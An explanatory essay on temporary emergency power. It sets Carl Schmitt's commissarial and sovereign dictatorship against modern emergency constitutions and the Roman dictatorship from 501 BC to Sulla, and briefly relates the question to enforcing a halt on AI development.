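# Commissarial and sovereign dictatorship: theories of temporary emergency power, from Rome to a halt on AI development

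## Temporary emergency power and the question of what it restores

Temporary emergency power is authority beyond what the law ordinarily permits, held by an official or a government for the length of a crisis. Its usual modern form is the state of emergency, a declared period in which a government may use powers the law otherwise withholds or suspend rights it otherwise protects. About nine in ten of the world's constitutions now provide for states of emergency, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions* explains that such provisions commonly let a government limit some rights, set aside some checks on the executive and even delay elections, with the general aim of restoring normality.

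An older name for this kind of power is dictatorship. The word comes from the Roman Republic, where a dictator held an extraordinary office for one stated task and gave it up when the task was done. In 1921 the German constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt distinguished two kinds of dictatorship. A commissarial dictatorship is commissioned by an existing constitutional order to restore that order in an emergency. A sovereign dictatorship sets the existing order aside and holds power until a new one is in place, usually in the name of the people. Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's extrajudicial killings. Scholars still argue over whether his earlier theory can be separated from that choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*.

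The distinction bears on the current dispute over halting AI development. Enforcing a stop to the building of more capable systems would require power over developers who want to continue. Whoever held that power would have to name the authority that granted it and say when it would end, or else admit to founding a new order.

### What an emergency mandate consists of

Schmitt returned to the subject in 1926 in a short encyclopedia article, which the journal Endnotes publishes in English. He defines dictatorship as state power free of legal constraints, exercised to overcome an abnormal state of affairs such as war or civil unrest. The definition includes both the idea of a normal state of affairs, which the dictatorship is supposed to restore or bring about, and a set of legal barriers, which the dictatorship suspends for that purpose.

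A dictatorship must both suspend legal barriers and aim at a normal condition. A government that fights a flood with its everyday powers suspends no barriers, so it is not a dictatorship, however energetic it is. A ruler who suspends the law with no normal condition in view is not a dictator in this sense either. In a passage from his 1921 book that the historian Behrends quotes in *Dictatorship*, Schmitt calls a dictatorship that does not aim to make itself redundant "an arbitrary despotism".

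In an invented example, a river floods half a city. Under the city's charter, the council may declare a flood emergency, which allows the mayor to seize any private boat to move people and supplies. She must give each owner a receipt and may take nothing but boats. When the council votes that the flood is over, the boats go back to their owners.

The mayor's mandate, meaning the grant of emergency power, has five parts:

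- who declares the emergency (the council)
- who holds the power (the mayor)
- for what task (moving people and supplies)
- with what limits (boats only, against a receipt)
- who decides that it is over (the council again)

This list shortens six questions that Bjørnskov and Voigt think every emergency constitution has to answer, at least implicitly. They ask separately what conditions justify an emergency and who monitors whether the holder stays within the law. The shorter list treats the first question as part of the task and the second as part of the limits, since a limit does little if nobody can check whether the holder obeys it.

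A drafter can easily leave one of the five blank. *Dictatorship*, by the political theorist Kalyvas, points out that Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted his model republic to have a dictator for times of danger but never said which body would declare the danger. Modern constitutions usually specify who declares an emergency, and most often it is a single person. In 2017 the head of state could declare one under 129 of the 159 emergency constitutions for which Bjørnskov and Voigt have data, or 81 percent, compared with 59 percent in 1950. A little over half of such constitutions required some other body to approve the declaration. In the flooded city, the body that declares the emergency does not hold the emergency power. The council gains no boats by declaring a flood, so it has less reason to declare one when there is none.

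The task matters because it supplies the test for whether the crisis has ended. In a flood, anyone can see whether the water has gone down. But about a quarter of emergency constitutions now list "general danger" among the grounds for an emergency, and it is much harder to tell when general danger has passed.

Constitutions differ most in the limits they place on emergency power. Some grant "all powers necessary", while others list at length what the government may do. A few forbid any amendment of the constitution during an emergency, or make every emergency decree lapse when the emergency ends. These rules bear directly on Schmitt's distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship, because a holder of emergency power bound by both can do a great deal of harm but cannot lawfully turn the emergency into a new legal order.

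An emergency mandate can expire on a set date, or some person or body can have the job of ending it. Bjørnskov and Voigt think it reasonable to give that job to someone other than the holder of the emergency powers, given the risk that an emergency slides into permanent autocracy. The share of constitutions that confine an emergency to a set period and make any extension depend on the legislature rose from just under 19 percent in 1979 to about 36 percent in 2017, so most still lacked that protection.

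### Restoring an order and founding one

In the ordinary version of the story, the water recedes, the council votes, the mayor returns the boats, and the charter applies as it did before. This is a small-scale example of commissarial dictatorship. The mayor overrode the owners' property rights, but she acted under the charter and on behalf of the legal order to which those rights belong. Bjørnskov and Voigt call emergency constitutions "paradoxical documents" because their declared goal is to re-establish constitutional order by suspending it for a while.

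In a different ending, the mayor announces that the old charter caused the disaster because it let landlords build on the flood plain. She declares it void and says she will keep the boats, and take whatever else she needs, until the city has a charter under which this cannot happen again. She may be right about the flood plain, and she may even rule more gently than before, but she has become a sovereign dictator, because her power does not come from any existing charter and will not end with a return to the old state of affairs.

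The seizure looks the same in both stories, so a boat owner watching from the quay could not tell the two mayors apart. Schmitt distinguishes the two kinds of dictatorship by where the power comes from and what condition is supposed to end it, not by how harsh the measures are. He writes in the 1926 article that a commissarial dictator may have extremely extensive powers and still remain within the constitutional order.

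Sovereign dictatorship also does not require a single strongman. Schmitt's standard example is a national assembly that sits after a revolution, when the old constitution has gone and the new one is not yet in force. He names the French National Assembly of 1848 and the German assembly that met at Weimar in 1919. Each held state power without legal restriction until it had produced a constitution. His more worrying example is a revolutionary party that seizes the state in the name of the people's true will and promises to rule only until the people can express that will freely. The party itself decides when that moment has come, and so takes over the fifth part of the mandate.

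Such a body claims constituent power, the power to make a constitution. Theorists distinguish this from constituted powers, which a constitution grants to institutions such as parliaments, courts and presidents. Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues (2021) note in *Constituent power and its institutions* that none of these institutions constituted itself. The modern idea of constituent power goes back to Emmanuel Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution, who argued in 1789 that the Third Estate (everyone outside the nobility and the clergy) had the right to give France a new constitutional order. In a passage quoted by Kalyvas in *Constituent Power*, he wrote that constituent power is "not subordinated to a previous constitution".

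Amending a constitution is a different act from making one. If the city's council bans building on the flood plain by following the charter's amendment procedure, it uses a constituted power, however large the change. If the mayor replaces the charter by decree and says that the people of the city want this, she claims constituent power on their behalf. A commissarial dictator can produce the commission that grants the power, but nobody can verify the mayor's claim by looking up a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when the old constitution is gone and the new one is not yet in force, no formal procedure exists for finding out what the public wants.

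Sieyès meant the idea to restrain governments as well as to authorise revolutions. The people establish the constitutional order, and the institutions they set up cannot rewrite their own mandate. On this reading, the second mayor does what no holder of granted power may do. Revolutionaries invoke the concept to justify a sovereign dictatorship, but it is also grounds for objecting to any official who drifts into one.

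Kalyvas is one critic of the line between restoring and founding. He defines dictatorship as power temporarily released from its usual limits to preserve something from a threat to its existence, and he argues that this core stayed the same from Rome to Lenin, against Schmitt's claim of a break around the French Revolution. The thing to be preserved has been a republic, a class, a nation and even a revolution. If he is right, we learn very little from a promise to preserve something, because every holder of emergency power makes one. This seems a good reason to look past the stated purpose, though a holder who answers to a working legal order still differs from one who has swept it away.

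People also disagree about what is normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its account of Schmitt that, in a divided society, a decision about what counts as normal will side with one group against another. When the first mayor hands back the boats and the old charter resumes, the landlords also get the flood plain back. Restoring the old order is a narrower claim to power than founding a new one, but it still favours whoever did well out of the old order.

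### An office, and the character of a ruler

Most people now use "dictator" for someone who rules by force and answers to nobody, so "commissarial dictatorship" sounds like an excuse. Behrends traces the present meaning largely to the twentieth century, above all to the Russian Revolution, after which "dictatorship" came to mean the opposite of democracy. Before that, writers who wanted to condemn a ruler usually spoke of tyranny or despotism.

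Tyranny began as an idea about character. Márquez (2025) argues in *Ancient Tyranny and Modern Dictatorship* that for classical Greek writers, a tyrant was a single ruler who governed for his own benefit and by his own desires. A king differed from a tyrant by ruling justly, and these writers paid little attention to who had a right to the position. Dictatorship came from Roman legal thought and named an office, so asking whether someone was a dictator meant asking about an appointment and its scope.

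So the two words describe different things. A greedy and spiteful person could lawfully be dictator, and a kind one could hold absolute power without a commission. The office also gives critics a standard for judging abuse. If the mayor sends the best boats to her cousin's warehouse, she has gone outside her mandate, and people can object to that without first settling whether she is wicked. Márquez writes that, in law, a Roman dictator who turned tyrant "had exceeded his authority".

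This older sense survives among constitutional lawyers. Levinson and Balkin, in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, use the term for any arrangement that gives a person or institution the right to make and apply binding rules and decisions without timely legal checks. They deny that "constitutional dictatorship" is a contradiction in terms and find elements of such an arrangement in the modern American presidency. The word "timely" matters because a court may still review what happened once the emergency is over.

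But Kalyvas shows in *The Tyranny of Dictatorship* (2007) that two Greek historians of Rome, Dionysius of Halicarnassus and Appian of Alexandria, already compared the dictator to the tyrant. They treated dictatorship as a temporary tyranny and the tyrant as a permanent dictator, so the two differed only in duration.

### Why the power may not end

A time limit is a weak safeguard on emergency power. Kalyvas relates that the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in the seventeenth century that a Roman dictator was a sovereign "for a Time". On this view, the dictator could do everything an absolute king could during his term, and nobody could annul his acts. If so, it is unclear what would make him give up power when the term ran out.

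Power large enough to end a crisis may also be large enough for its holder to keep it afterwards. An emergency mandate works by removing obstacles, and some of those obstacles would later have forced the holder to give the power back. The first mayor, for example, has a properly drafted mandate, and only the council can declare the flood over. But the council chamber is across the water, and the mayor has all the boats. She can stay in power without repealing a word of the charter if no boat comes for the councillors.

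Bjørnskov and Voigt note that some governments have also used a state of emergency to dissolve the legislature and so remove a check on their power. In 2017, only 15 percent of emergency provisions explicitly prohibited this. Armenia's 1995 constitution went further in favour of those holding emergency power by barring any vote of no confidence during an emergency.

The obvious remedy is to preserve a counter-power, meaning any office, body or group that can still obstruct or remove the holder of emergency power during the emergency. But a counter-power can also weaken the emergency response. If a town reserves a boat so that its council can check the mayor, that boat can't be used for rescues, and a council that can obstruct an abusive mayor can also obstruct a competent one at the worst moment. People who design emergency powers disagree mainly about how much of this risk to accept.

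Some evidence suggests that written limits do not hold by themselves. Research summarised in *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that giving the executive large discretionary powers in an emergency often leads to unlawful conduct. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that permissive emergency provisions and, surprisingly, a better rule of law raised the risk. Unlawful conduct is still a lesser failure than refusing to give up emergency powers, because a government can break the rules for three months and then hand its powers back on time.

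## The Roman dictatorship from 501 to 202 BC

Two elected consuls led the Roman Republic. Each served for one year and could veto the other. According to Roman tradition, this system followed the expulsion of a tyrannical king. The system made it hard for another tyrant to take power, but it also made quick decisions difficult when the consuls disagreed or were both away with their armies, and the dictatorship was a way around this problem.

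The traditional lists start with Titus Larcius in 501 BC, when neighbouring Latin tribes threatened the city. The Romans used the office regularly until 202 BC, the year they decisively defeated Carthage, and then named no dictator for more than a century. Sulla and Caesar took the title in the first century BC, but the historian Devereaux, in *The Roman Dictatorship*, regards theirs as a new office under an old name.

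Rome had no written constitution. Most of the rules were customs, and historians have to work them out from what the dictators did.

### From nomination to resignation

The process usually began when the Senate, a council of former magistrates that could advise but not command, recommended that the consuls name a dictator. According to Devereaux, the consuls refused only once, in 431 BC. The tribunes of the plebs, officials who protected the interests of ordinary citizens, then made them comply. The two consuls still could not agree on a name, so they drew lots for the right to choose.

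A consul could name anyone except himself as dictator. He usually chose a former consul with experience of command, but no rule required this. In 249 BC the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher lost a naval battle, and the Senate told him to name a dictator. He was so angry that he named his freedman, Claudius Glicia, who as a former slave could not have stood for any elected office. The outcry forced Glicia to resign, but his name still went into the official lists because the appointment had been valid.

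The nomination took place at night. In *Ab urbe condita*, his history of Rome, Livy describes how envoys from the Senate asked the consul Fabius in 310 BC to name his enemy Lucius Papirius as dictator. Fabius left without answering, but at midnight he named Papirius. When the envoys thanked him for his self-command, he dismissed them without a word. According to a 2022 review of *Dictator* (2021), the historian Mark Wilson's study of the office, Wilson suggests that the night ritual set the dictator apart from ordinary magistrates.

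The new dictator chose a deputy, the master of the horse. The curiate assembly, Rome's oldest voting body, could then vote to confirm the dictator's imperium, the power to command armies and hold courts. Historians know of no case in which the assembly refused, and the vote may have been optional.

The dictator could not dismiss his deputy, whose term ended when the dictator's did. Normally the deputy was clearly junior, but the people could change this. In 217 BC, with Hannibal's army in Italy, they checked the dictator Fabius Maximus, although he was doing well, by giving his master of the horse, Marcus Minucius, the same powers. An inscription honouring Fabius, which Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* quotes in translation, records that he later had to come to the aid of Minucius and his beaten army. Devereaux adds that the Romans later saw the undermining of Fabius as a disaster, because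 it led them to abandon his cautious strategy and then to lose the battle of Cannae in 216 BC.

Attendants called lictors walked ahead of Rome's senior magistrates, carrying bundles of rods as a sign of the magistrates' power to punish. A praetor, the magistrate below the consuls, had six lictors and a consul had twelve. A dictator had 24 outside the sacred boundary of the city but only twelve inside it. An old law also required him to get permission to ride a horse on campaign. In *Life of Fabius Maximus*, Plutarch guesses that the law was meant either to keep the commander with the infantry or, since his power otherwise equalled a tyrant's, to make him visibly depend on the people in at least one respect.

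The last step, the dictator's resignation, looks like the weakest part of the Roman procedure. The Senate said when an emergency had begun, but it had no regular procedure for declaring one over. The review of *Dictator* describes abdication as being at the dictator's discretion, so he also controlled the fifth of the five parts of an emergency mandate, the decision that the crisis has ended.

The one formal way to cut an appointment short was for priests called augurs to find a fault in the religious procedure, which forced the dictator to step down. This happened in 327 BC to a dictator appointed to hold elections. In 217 BC Lucius Veturius Philo resigned after fourteen days because of irregularities in his appointment. The augurs considered only how a man had become dictator, so they could not end an appointment because Rome no longer needed him.

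### The causa

The Romans called a dictator's stated task his causa. The formulas for it in the ancient records range from very broad to very narrow.

| Task | Latin formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with a military crisis | *rei gerundae causa* | Lucius Papirius, 325 BC |
| Putting down sedition | *seditionis sedandae causa* | Publius Manlius Capitolinus, 368 BC |
| Holding elections when the consuls could not | *comitiorum habendorum causa* | Lucius Veturius Philo, 217 BC |
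| Hammering a nail into a temple wall, as a rite against plague | *clavi figendi causa* | Lucius Manlius Capitolinus, 363 BC |
| Enrolling new senators | *senatus legendi causa* | Marcus Fabius Buteo, 216 BC |

The formula for a military crisis means only "for the business to be done", which is hardly more precise than the "general danger" of some modern constitutions. Circumstances limited the dictator's task, since everyone knew which enemy the Senate had in mind. Some scholars think the Romans began to distinguish the formulas only in 368 BC, and that later writers supplied them for earlier dictators.

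Manius Valerius, dictator in 494 BC according to tradition, treated his task as a limit on his power. He took office during a war, while the plebs, the common citizens, were in revolt at home. He defeated the foreign enemy and then advised the Senate to compromise with the plebs, but it refused. In Devereaux's account, Valerius told the senators that he could not settle an internal quarrel with powers he had received for a military problem, and he resigned early. The people cheered him for it. With an army in the field and a cause that many Romans supported, he had about as good an excuse for staying on as any dictator in the tradition.

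In 216 BC, after many senators had died at Cannae, Rome made Marcus Fabius Buteo dictator only to fill the empty seats in the Senate. He added new members but said he had no authority to remove men enrolled by earlier censors, the officials in charge of the membership list. He resigned as soon as he had finished, while another dictator, Marcus Junius Pera, was still commanding the war against Hannibal.

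The most famous dictator is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus, who, according to legend, left his plough to take command. In 458 BC he rescued a consul whose army the enemy had surrounded, and he gave up the dictatorship after fifteen days. A speaker in Livy recalls that Cincinnatus punished the rescued consul only by keeping him in the army as second in command. In 439 BC Cincinnatus, or perhaps a relative, became dictator again to deal with trouble inside the city, and resigned after 21 days. Devereaux points out that dictators regularly laid down their power, and that only the speed was unusual. He thinks an ambitious Roman gained more from solving a crisis quickly and resigning in public than from serving out a short term and achieving little.

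One dictator probably tried to go beyond his task. In 363 BC Rome was suffering from an epidemic that nothing seemed to cure. According to Livy, as quoted by Key to Umbria, older men remembered that a dictator had once ended a pestilence by fixing a nail, and the Senate ordered the appointment of a dictator to do it again. Lucius Manlius Capitolinus was appointed, and he then began raising troops for a war against the Hernici, a neighbouring people. Opponents forced him to resign before he could begin the campaign, and he faced prosecution the following year.

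### How many dictators there were

Historians give different totals, partly because they count different things. Devereaux counts roughly 70 men who served about 85 terms between 501 and 202 BC. *The role and development of the Roman dictatorship over three centuries*, the University of Michigan Press page for Wilson's book, also says the Romans used the office at least 85 times. The legal theorist van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, counts 88 dictatorships down to 202 BC. The evidence for some names and dates is poor enough to explain a difference of three.

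The Dutch legal historian Marc de Wilde counts 94 recorded dictators, compared with van den Berge's 88. De Wilde probably includes the first century BC, when Sulla held one dictatorship and Caesar four. Adding those to van den Berge's count gives 93.

The review of *Dictator* gives the lowest figure, 66 cases, and says that a dictator tried to stay in office beyond his mandate in only one of them. The reviewer does not explain the number, but it is close to the number of men who held the office, so it may count people rather than terms. He does not name the offender either, though Manlius, who was appointed to drive in a nail, fits the description well.

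On any of these counts, the Romans named a dictator about once every three or four years, so the office was more ordinary than its reputation suggests. According to the same review, by the fourth and third centuries BC they often used a dictator as an extra magistrate when the consuls were busy elsewhere. On the standard lists, about a third of the dictators before 201 BC had a job such as running an election or performing a rite. Eight dictators in the period of the war with Hannibal took office to hold elections.

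Devereaux notes that none of the roughly 85 dictatorships ended with the dictator seizing the state or leading a major insurrection. But a dictator appointed to hammer in a nail had no army, so his stepping down proves little about the safety of emergency power. The stronger evidence comes from the some 55 or 60 dictatorships, about two-thirds of the total, that dealt with a war or a revolt. None of those dictators kept power either.

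The early dictatorships are also doubtful. According to Key to Umbria, Wilson lists 20 before the constitutional reforms of 367 BC, and the historian Tim Cornell judges many of them extremely uncertain. The general Marcus Furius Camillus supposedly held five dictatorships between 396 and 367 BC, but Cornell thinks only the first has a serious claim to be historical. Cornell trusts the record more after 366 BC. Cincinnatus and Manius Valerius both belong to the doubtful period, so the best-known examples of a dictator giving up power early are among the hardest to verify.

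### The six-month term

Many modern accounts say that a dictator could serve for no more than six months. The German historian Theodor Mommsen gave the claim its most definite form in the nineteenth century. In van den Berge's summary, Mommsen held that a dictatorship had a relative limit, which came when the consul who had named the dictator left office, and an absolute limit of six months.

Van den Berge thinks Mommsen read more law into the evidence than it contains. Mommsen wanted to describe the Roman constitution as a closed system of legal principles, as earlier scholars had done for Roman private law, so he concentrated on formal powers and limits about which the ancient authors say little. De Wilde reread those authors and concluded that there was no absolute time limit. By his count, six of the 94 recorded dictators stayed in office significantly longer than six months, and no surviving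 source reports a controversy about it. Wilson also treats the six-month term as a myth.

Livy and the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus both report a six-month limit for the first dictators, so the idea is ancient even if it is a myth. According to the review, Wilson answers that the rule may have applied to those men and then fallen out of use, because they set the example of resigning as soon as the task was done. Livy also has one dictator object to a six-month grant of power as irregular, which would be strange if every dictator received one.

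Historians who accept that the dictator's term was limited to six months disagree about the limit's origin. One explanation is the length of the campaigning season. Ridley reports another from the nineteenth-century historian Niebuhr, who thought that Rome and its Latin allies had taken turns commanding their joint army. Niebuhr similarly explained the dictator's 24 lictors as the combined attendants of two governments.

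The case against the limit depends heavily on who de Wilde's six dictators were, and van den Berge gives the number without the names. The obvious candidates are Sulla, Caesar and the dictators of the four "dictator years" (333, 324, 309 and 301 BC). Sulla and Caesar both held the title for far longer than six months, but under new laws and after a gap of more than a century, so they are poor evidence of how the early office worked. The official lists of magistrates show a dictator and no consuls in each of those four years, which would mean that each dictator served a full year.

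Modern historians usually reject these four years as inventions. Livy does not include them. Key to Umbria shows that, in at least the last three cases, he places the dictator's deeds under the consuls of the previous year.

The six dictators who overstayed in de Wilde's count may be those of the four dictator years plus Sulla and Caesar, though the matching total could be a coincidence. If these are the six, then no reliably recorded dictator before 202 BC overstayed, and the count is no evidence about whether the early office had a six-month limit. If the six are other men, the count is strong evidence against Mommsen. Even then, someone would have to show how we know the length of their terms, since the traditional dates before 300 BC are not reliable to the year.

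Wilson also argues that if law or custom had fixed the term at six months, Sulla would not have exceeded it and put the validity of all his acts at risk. This argument seems weak because, as Devereaux describes it, a special law appointed Sulla and set no time limit, so he could stay for years without breaking the terms of his appointment. Devereaux himself accepts the traditional rule that a dictator served for six months or until he had finished the task, whichever came first.

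The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since nobody in the dispute denies De Wilde's positive claim that a dictator should stay no longer than strictly necessary. A six-month maximum would have affected only a dictator whose task was unfinished after six months. It would not have affected Cincinnatus, who resigned with more than five months left.

### Laws that dictators passed

Writers on emergency power have often added a second legal limit, that a dictator could not change the constitution. This would make the Roman office a perfect example of commissarial dictatorship. In her 2009 book on states of emergency, the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar disputes that this limit existed. According to van den Berge, she presents the records of seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government, usually to deal with unrest or other social problems.

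Livy credits the dictator Mamercus Aemilius with such a law in the 430s BC, though it may not be one of Lazar's seven. It cut the term of the censors, who were among the most senior magistrates, to eighteen months. This change was not needed to win a war.

Devereaux maintains that dictators could not make law on their own authority, except perhaps within their task, but they could call an assembly and propose a law for it to vote on. This is compatible with Lazar's seven cases. If the assembly voted, the dictator was using the ordinary Roman procedure for making law and did not claim a power to found a new order, so in Schmitt's terms he was still a commissarial dictator.

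But the seven cases do weaken the idea that a dictator simply put things back as they were. In 368 BC Camillus tried to overpower the plebs in a long dispute with the patricians, the hereditary nobility. The next dictator, Publius Manlius Capitolinus, brought the plebs back and restored peace with a major compromise that changed the terms on which the two groups lived together. There may be no other way to restore peace in a civil conflict, because people are fighting about the old arrangement.

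### Why they gave the power back

The traditional explanation is that legal limits restrained the dictators. That explanation loses most of its support if the six-month term is doubtful and dictators could propose constitutional changes. Historians have offered two other explanations.

The first is trust and custom. De Wilde's *The Dictator's Trust* (2012) argues that moral and religious norms did as much as formal rules to prevent abuse, and that the most important norm was fides, or good faith. Van den Berge thinks the informal limits probably mattered more than the formal ones. Fides was both a legal idea and a goddess with a temple on the Capitol. Cicero wrote that in matters of fides one should consider what was meant, not only the words. By that standard, a dictator who kept to the letter of his task while exploiting it would still have broken faith.

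A breach of fides, or public faith, could also have practical consequences. In 150 BC the commander Servius Sulpicius Galba, who was not a dictator, faced prosecution for breaking it in a war in the Iberian peninsula.

Lazar and Wilson both find constraints on power outside the law. In her chapter *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship* (2009), Lazar argues that laws are only one of several things that constrain power, and that no state, even under extreme emergency powers, is ever wholly subject to one person's will. According to Díaz Fernández in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator* (2023), Wilson bases his account on need and trust. A dictator was appointed to meet a need, and his authority reached only as far as that need. The Senate and people trusted the consul to choose the right man, and everyone trusted that man to resign afterwards. Custom supported this trust, and Wilson thinks custom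 guided Roman conduct more firmly than any statute.

Devereaux's less flattering explanation is that the dictators lacked the means to take over the state even if they wanted to. The consuls and other magistrates stayed in office, and a dictator who announced he was staying on would have lost their cooperation. The tribunes remained outside his control, and by the third century BC they had considerable power to obstruct him. His soldiers were citizen militiamen, so he would have had to persuade voters to abolish their own assemblies, and he commanded the soldiers too briefly to win their personal loyalty. He also needed the Senate's permission to draw money from the treasury.

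Some stories in the tradition fit this account. In 368 BC the tribunes reportedly forced Camillus to step down, although Cornell doubts this dictatorship. In 325 BC the dictator Papirius wanted to punish his master of the horse, another Fabius, the one who would later name him dictator in silence. Livy has Fabius's father appeal to the people, arguing that even a king had once submitted to such an appeal, and Papirius follow him to the assembly, where he had to face the argument in public. Van den Berge, by contrast, states that citizens had no right of appeal against a dictator's decisions. Livy's scene suggests that the Romans, or at least later Romans, disagreed about this.

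The weakness of the trust explanation is that Romans still valued fides, or good faith, long after the dictatorship had stopped being safe. Cicero, the main witness for its importance, lived through the dictatorships of Sulla and Caesar. If good faith had been enough to restrain a dictator in 300 BC, it is hard to see why it failed in Cicero's lifetime, unless something else had changed. Devereaux's explanation is that commanders by then were keeping the same armies for years.

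His own explanation also has a gap. It holds that dictators had no loyal armies because their commands were short, but their commands were short partly because they kept resigning, so it doesn't explain why the first few resigned. The review of *Dictator* also calls the claim that dictators could not count on a loyal army open to discussion.

Custom and the power of other magistrates probably worked together to restrain dictators. The other magistrates could obstruct a dictator who overstayed, but they had to agree that he was overstaying, and a known causa made that easier. When Lucius Manlius raised an army in 363 BC, everybody in Rome knew that he had been appointed to hammer in a nail, so his opponents did not have to debate whether the emergency was over.

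The ancient evidence can't show how much each part contributed. Livy was born in 59 BC, more than four centuries after the first dictator, and he wrote partly to give his readers examples of good and bad character. Díaz Fernández warns that most of the sources are very late and that the memory of Sulla and Caesar distorts their account of the office. A writer who had seen Caesar's dictatorship had a strong motive to make Cincinnatus look unselfish. The stories about fides are therefore better evidence for what Romans of Livy's time admired than for what restrained a general in 458 BC. The lack of any recorded usurper is harder to dismiss, at least after 366 BC, because hostile families would have had good reason to remember one.

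## Sulla, Caesar and the end of the dictatorship, 202 to 44 BC

After 202 BC the Romans stopped naming dictators, though they did not abolish the office. About 120 years passed before Lucius Cornelius Sulla took the title in 82 BC. Rome had many emergencies in between, including slave revolts, political killings in the city and a war against its Italian allies.

### Why Rome stopped naming dictators

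In a passage translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Sulla As Dictator and the Evils of Civil War*, the Roman historian Velleius Paterculus claims that the Romans stopped appointing dictators because they feared a dictator's power more than the dangers that would have called for one. But Velleius knew what Sulla and Caesar had later done with the office, which no one in 180 BC could have known. Modern historians look instead at who took over the dictator's work.

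Promagistrates, who commanded armies with the power of a consul or praetor without holding that office during the year, took over most of the fighting. According to the review of *Dictator*, Wilson thinks they resembled dictators because the Senate gave each of them a single assignment, but Rome could have many of them at once. They could also serve anywhere, while dictators almost never left Italy. In Cassius Dio's history, written in the third century AD, a speaker recalls that only one dictator ever served abroad, in Sicily, and achieved nothing there.

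With promagistrates fighting the distant wars, at least one consul could usually stay in Rome and hold the elections, so the Romans no longer needed dictators for that either. The Senate also dealt with more matters itself. Díaz Fernández gives the example of the Bacchanalia of 186 BC, an alarm over secret religious rites. Wilson adds that the nobles preferred to act as a group and had become reluctant to trust one man with the most serious tasks.

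From 121 BC the Senate could also respond to trouble inside the city with what historians call the "ultimate decree", which urged the consuls to see that the republic came to no harm. Consuls who received it used force against citizens without trial, and Romans argued afterwards over whether the decree had made this legal. It created no new official, and the only task it set was the safety of the state, so critics had less to hold a consul to than they would have had with a dictator's causa. Caesar faced the decree as a praetor in 62 BC. He lost his office for a time and then made peace with his opponents, according to the historian Robert Broughton's entries in *Julius Caesar (cos. 59)*.

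By Sulla's day, others did everything a dictator had once done. Díaz Fernández notes that nobody seems to have asked for a dictator even when the rebel slave Spartacus threatened Rome. But that war came in the 70s BC, after Sulla's dictatorship, so the Romans may have avoided the office because they remembered him.

### The lex Valeria

Sulla took Rome by force twice. As consul in 88 BC he marched his army on the city after his enemies stripped him of his next command. He then fought King Mithridates in the East, and in 83 BC he landed in Italy with the same soldiers to fight the faction that had taken power in his absence. By late 82 BC one of that year's consuls was dead and the other had fled to Sicily.

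Without a consul, nobody could hold elections or name a dictator in the usual way. The customary remedy was an interrex, who held office for five days to have new consuls elected. Appian says in *Civil Wars* that Sulla left the city and told the Senate to choose one. The senators chose Lucius Valerius Flaccus and expected him to hold an election. Sulla then wrote to Flaccus that Rome needed a dictator with no fixed term, who would serve until the city, Italy and the government were stable again, and at the end of the letter he suggested himself.

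Flaccus put a law to the people, the lex Valeria. Appian describes it as a pretence of an election, which the Romans accepted because they had no other. According to Devereaux, an interrex had no authority to name a dictator or to propose a law that did so, and Flaccus also used the wrong assembly. But Sulla did not ignore procedure altogether. Vervaet (2004), in *The lex Valeria and Sulla's Empowerment as Dictator (82-79 BCE)*, finds that Flaccus first got clearance from the Senate and the augurs, and that the law ordered Flaccus to name Sulla dictator and himself master of the horse. The Senate's clearance may have meant little, since Sulla had addressed the Senate within earshot of the slaughter of some six thousand prisoners. Devereaux wonders whether this was the meeting at which it chose Flaccus.

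The law gave Sulla a causa that no dictator had held before, "to write laws and to reconstitute the republic" (*legibus scribundis et rei publicae constituendae*). "Reconstitute the republic" can mean restoring the old order or establishing a new one, which makes Sulla hard to classify under Schmitt's distinction.

Sulla's powers were also new. Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, writes that Sulla held supreme command across the Roman world, that he could put any citizen to death without appeal, and that everything he did as dictator had the force of law without the assembly vote earlier dictators had needed. Devereaux adds that Sulla could appoint and expel senators, and that the tribunes could no longer obstruct him.

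The law that made Sulla dictator set no end date. Appian concludes that Sulla became an absolute tyrant for as long as he pleased. Vervaet argues instead that a commission to reconstitute the republic carried a duty to resign once the republic was working again, and that the law therefore did not make Sulla dictator for life.

Vervaet relies here on Ugo Coli, an Italian scholar who in 1953 divided Roman offices by how they ended. In his view, a consul's power lapsed on the last day of his year whatever he did, while a dictator's ended only when he formally resigned. A dictator who stayed on after finishing his task was abusing the office, but he still held it. Coli accepted the traditional six-month maximum and thought that a dictator who exceeded it also kept his office until he resigned. If he is right, even a genuine six-month limit only set the date by which a dictator ought to resign,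 unlike a modern sunset clause, which ends a power automatically.

Sulla therefore broke with custom mainly because nobody else could judge when his task was complete, and less because his dictatorship had no end date. Any Roman could see whether an invading army had left, whereas Sulla's task was to reconstitute the republic, and only he could say when that was done. He had effectively set all five parts of his own mandate: he declared the emergency, proposed himself for the power, wrote the task, faced no legal limits and would decide when the dictatorship was over.

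### Sulla's reforms and abdication

Sulla is notorious for the proscriptions, published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property the state then seized. Appian counts ninety senators, fifteen former consuls and 2,600 knights (members of the wealthy class below the Senate) among those Sulla killed or banished. Velleius blames the proscriptions on the dictatorship, but Wilson argues that Sulla carried them out before he became dictator, as a proconsul with a victorious army, and that as dictator he mainly reformed institutions.

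Sulla intended most of his reforms to prevent careers like his own. According to Appian, a man had to serve as quaestor, a junior financial magistrate, before he could be praetor, and as praetor before he could be consul. He also had to wait ten years before holding the same office again. Anyone who had been a tribune was barred from all other offices, so ambitious men stopped wanting to be tribunes. Sulla added about 300 knights to the Senate. He also freed more than 10,000 slaves of proscribed men and made them citizens, which gave him a loyal following in the city, and he settled his veterans on land throughout Italy.

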